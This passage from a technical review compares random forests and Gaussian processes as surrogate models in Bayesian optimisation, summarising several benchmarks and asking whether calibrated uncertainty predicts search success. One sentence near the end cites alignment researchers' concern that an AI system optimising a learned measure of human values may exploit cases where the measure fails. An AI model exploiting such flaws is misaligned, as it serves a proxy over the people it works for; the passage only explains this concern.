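Liang, Gongora and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking the Performance of Bayesian Optimization across Multiple Experimental Materials Science Domains*, compared the two models on five sets of laboratory results, each with 94 to 600 experiments and three to five inputs. They hid the results and let each algorithm reveal them one at a time. The forest's uncertainty was the variation among the predictions of its 50 trees. The forest did about as well as a Gaussian process with a separate length scale for each input, and both generally beat a Gaussian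 process with one shared length scale.

The largest dataset contained 600 3D-printed structures. The forest and the Gaussian process with separate length scales found 80% of the toughest 5% after 30 to 40 experiments, while the Gaussian process with a shared length scale needed about 90. This gap between the two Gaussian processes fits the earlier suspicion that a shared length scale worsened the Gaussian process's results in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. The forest was ahead at first, but the Gaussian process with separate length scales overtook it once they had found about two thirds of the toughest structures.

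The two successful models started from the same two experiments, but their next choices overlapped as little as possible. By the time they had found 80% of the toughest structures, they had about three quarters of their experiments in common, and many of the shared experiments were on those structures. Liang and colleagues warn that forests extrapolate poorly and recommend spreading the first experiments widely. They also note that choosing from a fixed list may have favoured the forest slightly.

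Kim and Choi tested whether uncertainty estimates that look better also lead to better searches. Their oversampled forest worked well compared with other tree-based models on six standard functions with two to six inputs, and it tended to do better at choosing and tuning machine learning algorithms. But the ordinary forest did best on a food contamination problem with 25 yes-or-no inputs. They did not set out to beat Gaussian processes on every task. The two forests also differed less with more data when predicting a sine curve. With five points, the ordinary forest's divergence from a Gaussian process's predictions was 1.38, compared with 0.04 for the oversampled forest. With fifty points, both were within 0.01 of zero.

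Changing only the variance estimate can improve a search. Becker and colleagues scored searches on a scale where 0 is a random search with the same budget and 1 is a random search with a million evaluations. Replacing the inter-tree variance with the total variance, which includes the variance within leaves, raised their forest's score from 0.69 to 0.78. Two changes unrelated to the variance formula had larger effects. Taking the logarithm of the targets raised the score from 0.34 to 0.50, and a better method for maximising the acquisition function then raised it to 0.69.

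#### The 2026 benchmarks

Two recent benchmarks differ on which model better guides a search. *BOCoDe* (Yu, Hatterer and colleagues, 2026) collected 307 optimisation problems, 159 of them from engineering, and allowed 250 evaluations for each. One experiment on the engineering problems changed only the model and kept the rest of the search algorithm fixed. The Gaussian process tied for the best rank with TabICL, a pretrained network of the same general type as TabPFN, while TabPFN and the random forest ranked lower. The ranking of whole search algorithms changed between artificial functions and engineering problems. For problems without constraints, one algorithm rose from near the bottom to first place, but the differences on the engineering problems were not statistically significant.

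Krokidas, Rekatsinas and colleagues (2026), in *Frugal Bayesian Optimization*, judged Gaussian processes less favourably. They gave four models 1,000 evaluations each on eight artificial functions and nine realistic problems, including drug screening and the design of pressure vessels. One of the models, BASS, fits flexible curves called splines. The table shows each model's average rank, calculated from their published rankings, for how few evaluations it needed to find the best solutions (1 is best, 4 is worst).

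| Problems | Gaussian process | Random forest | NGBoost | BASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight artificial functions | 3.75 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.75 |
| Nine realistic problems | 2.33 | 2.56 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

On the realistic problems in the second row, the Gaussian process beat the forest five times out of nine and shared the best average rank. This does not support Krokidas and colleagues' description of it as consistently weak. Its poor reputation in this study comes from the artificial functions and from computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of data points. Computing time matters after 1,000 evaluations but hardly at all after fifty.

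#### Does calibration predict success?

Foldager and colleagues studied this directly. They ran searches of 100 evaluations on 128 artificial functions and six problems of tuning machine learning models. Besides Gaussian processes and forests, they used ensembles of neural networks and Bayesian neural networks, which put a probability distribution on the network's weights. These are the averages over three acquisition functions, with lower values better throughout:

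| Model | Calibration error, functions | Total regret, functions | Calibration error, tuning | Total regret, tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.015 | 18.3 | 0.014 | 1.60 |
| Random forest | 0.021 | 38.6 | 0.014 | 1.17 |
| Neural network ensemble | 0.028 | 21.7 | 0.037 | 0.95 |
| Bayesian neural network (larger version) | 0.108 | 80.9 | 0.109 | 2.98 |

Across all searches, calibration error and total regret had a correlation of 0.28 on the artificial functions and 0.42 on the tuning problems, largely because the Bayesian neural networks had both high calibration error and high regret. After controlling for the type of model, the correlation was −0.06 on the artificial functions, which is indistinguishable from zero, and −0.24 on the tuning problems. Within a model type, better calibration did not go with lower regret. On the tuning problems, the ensemble had the lowest regret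 even though its calibration error was more than twice that of the forest or the Gaussian process.

In another experiment, Foldager and colleagues multiplied every standard deviation by a constant during the search. All the models were somewhat overconfident, so increasing their standard deviations slightly improved calibration. But regret rose quickly for most models when the constant was above 1, and changed much less when it was below 1. Forests seemed to benefit from smaller standard deviations.

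Recalibration did not generally help either. On the tuning problems, a correction based on leave-one-out errors raised the Gaussian process's total regret from 1.60 to 1.84 and left the forest's almost unchanged (1.17 and 1.19). The correction had at most 100 points to learn from, and the Gaussian process's calibration became slightly worse, which could explain why regret did not fall. But in the first version of the paper, regret did not fall even when calibration improved. On artificial functions, Foldager and colleagues reduced the forest's calibration error from 0.039 to 0.014, but its total regret went from 18.5 to 19.8, a change well within chance variation.

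#### Why a successful search says little about calibration

A search can succeed with badly scaled uncertainties. With the lower confidence bound, doubling every standard deviation has the same effect as doubling $\kappa$, so a user who tunes $\kappa$ for good results corrects for miscalibration without noticing. Searches also depend heavily on the predicted means. If these already point to the right region, an overconfident model may find the optimum sooner because it selects fewer experiments elsewhere.

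A search also concentrates on promising inputs, so it may never reveal that the uncertainty is wrong elsewhere. Foldager and colleagues found that calibration on random inputs was worse after a search than after training on random points. On the artificial functions, the calibration error roughly tripled for both Gaussian processes and forests.

Choosing the candidate with the best prediction introduces a bias. If ten designs are equally good and their prediction errors are independent, the one with the best prediction will, on average, look better than it is by 1.5 standard deviations of the prediction error. Researchers in AI alignment have raised a similar concern about learned models in general: a system that optimises a learned measure of what people value may reach cases where that measure is no longer valid. They would like uncertainty estimates to flag such cases, but warn that a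 strong search can also find inputs where the uncertainty estimates fail.

Mistakes also have different consequences in the two uses. If an optimiser selects an experiment based on a bad prediction, the measured value goes into the training data, so the mistake uses up one experiment. If an engineer accepts a bad prediction because the stated uncertainty is small, no measurement follows to correct it, and the error may go unnoticed until the part fails.
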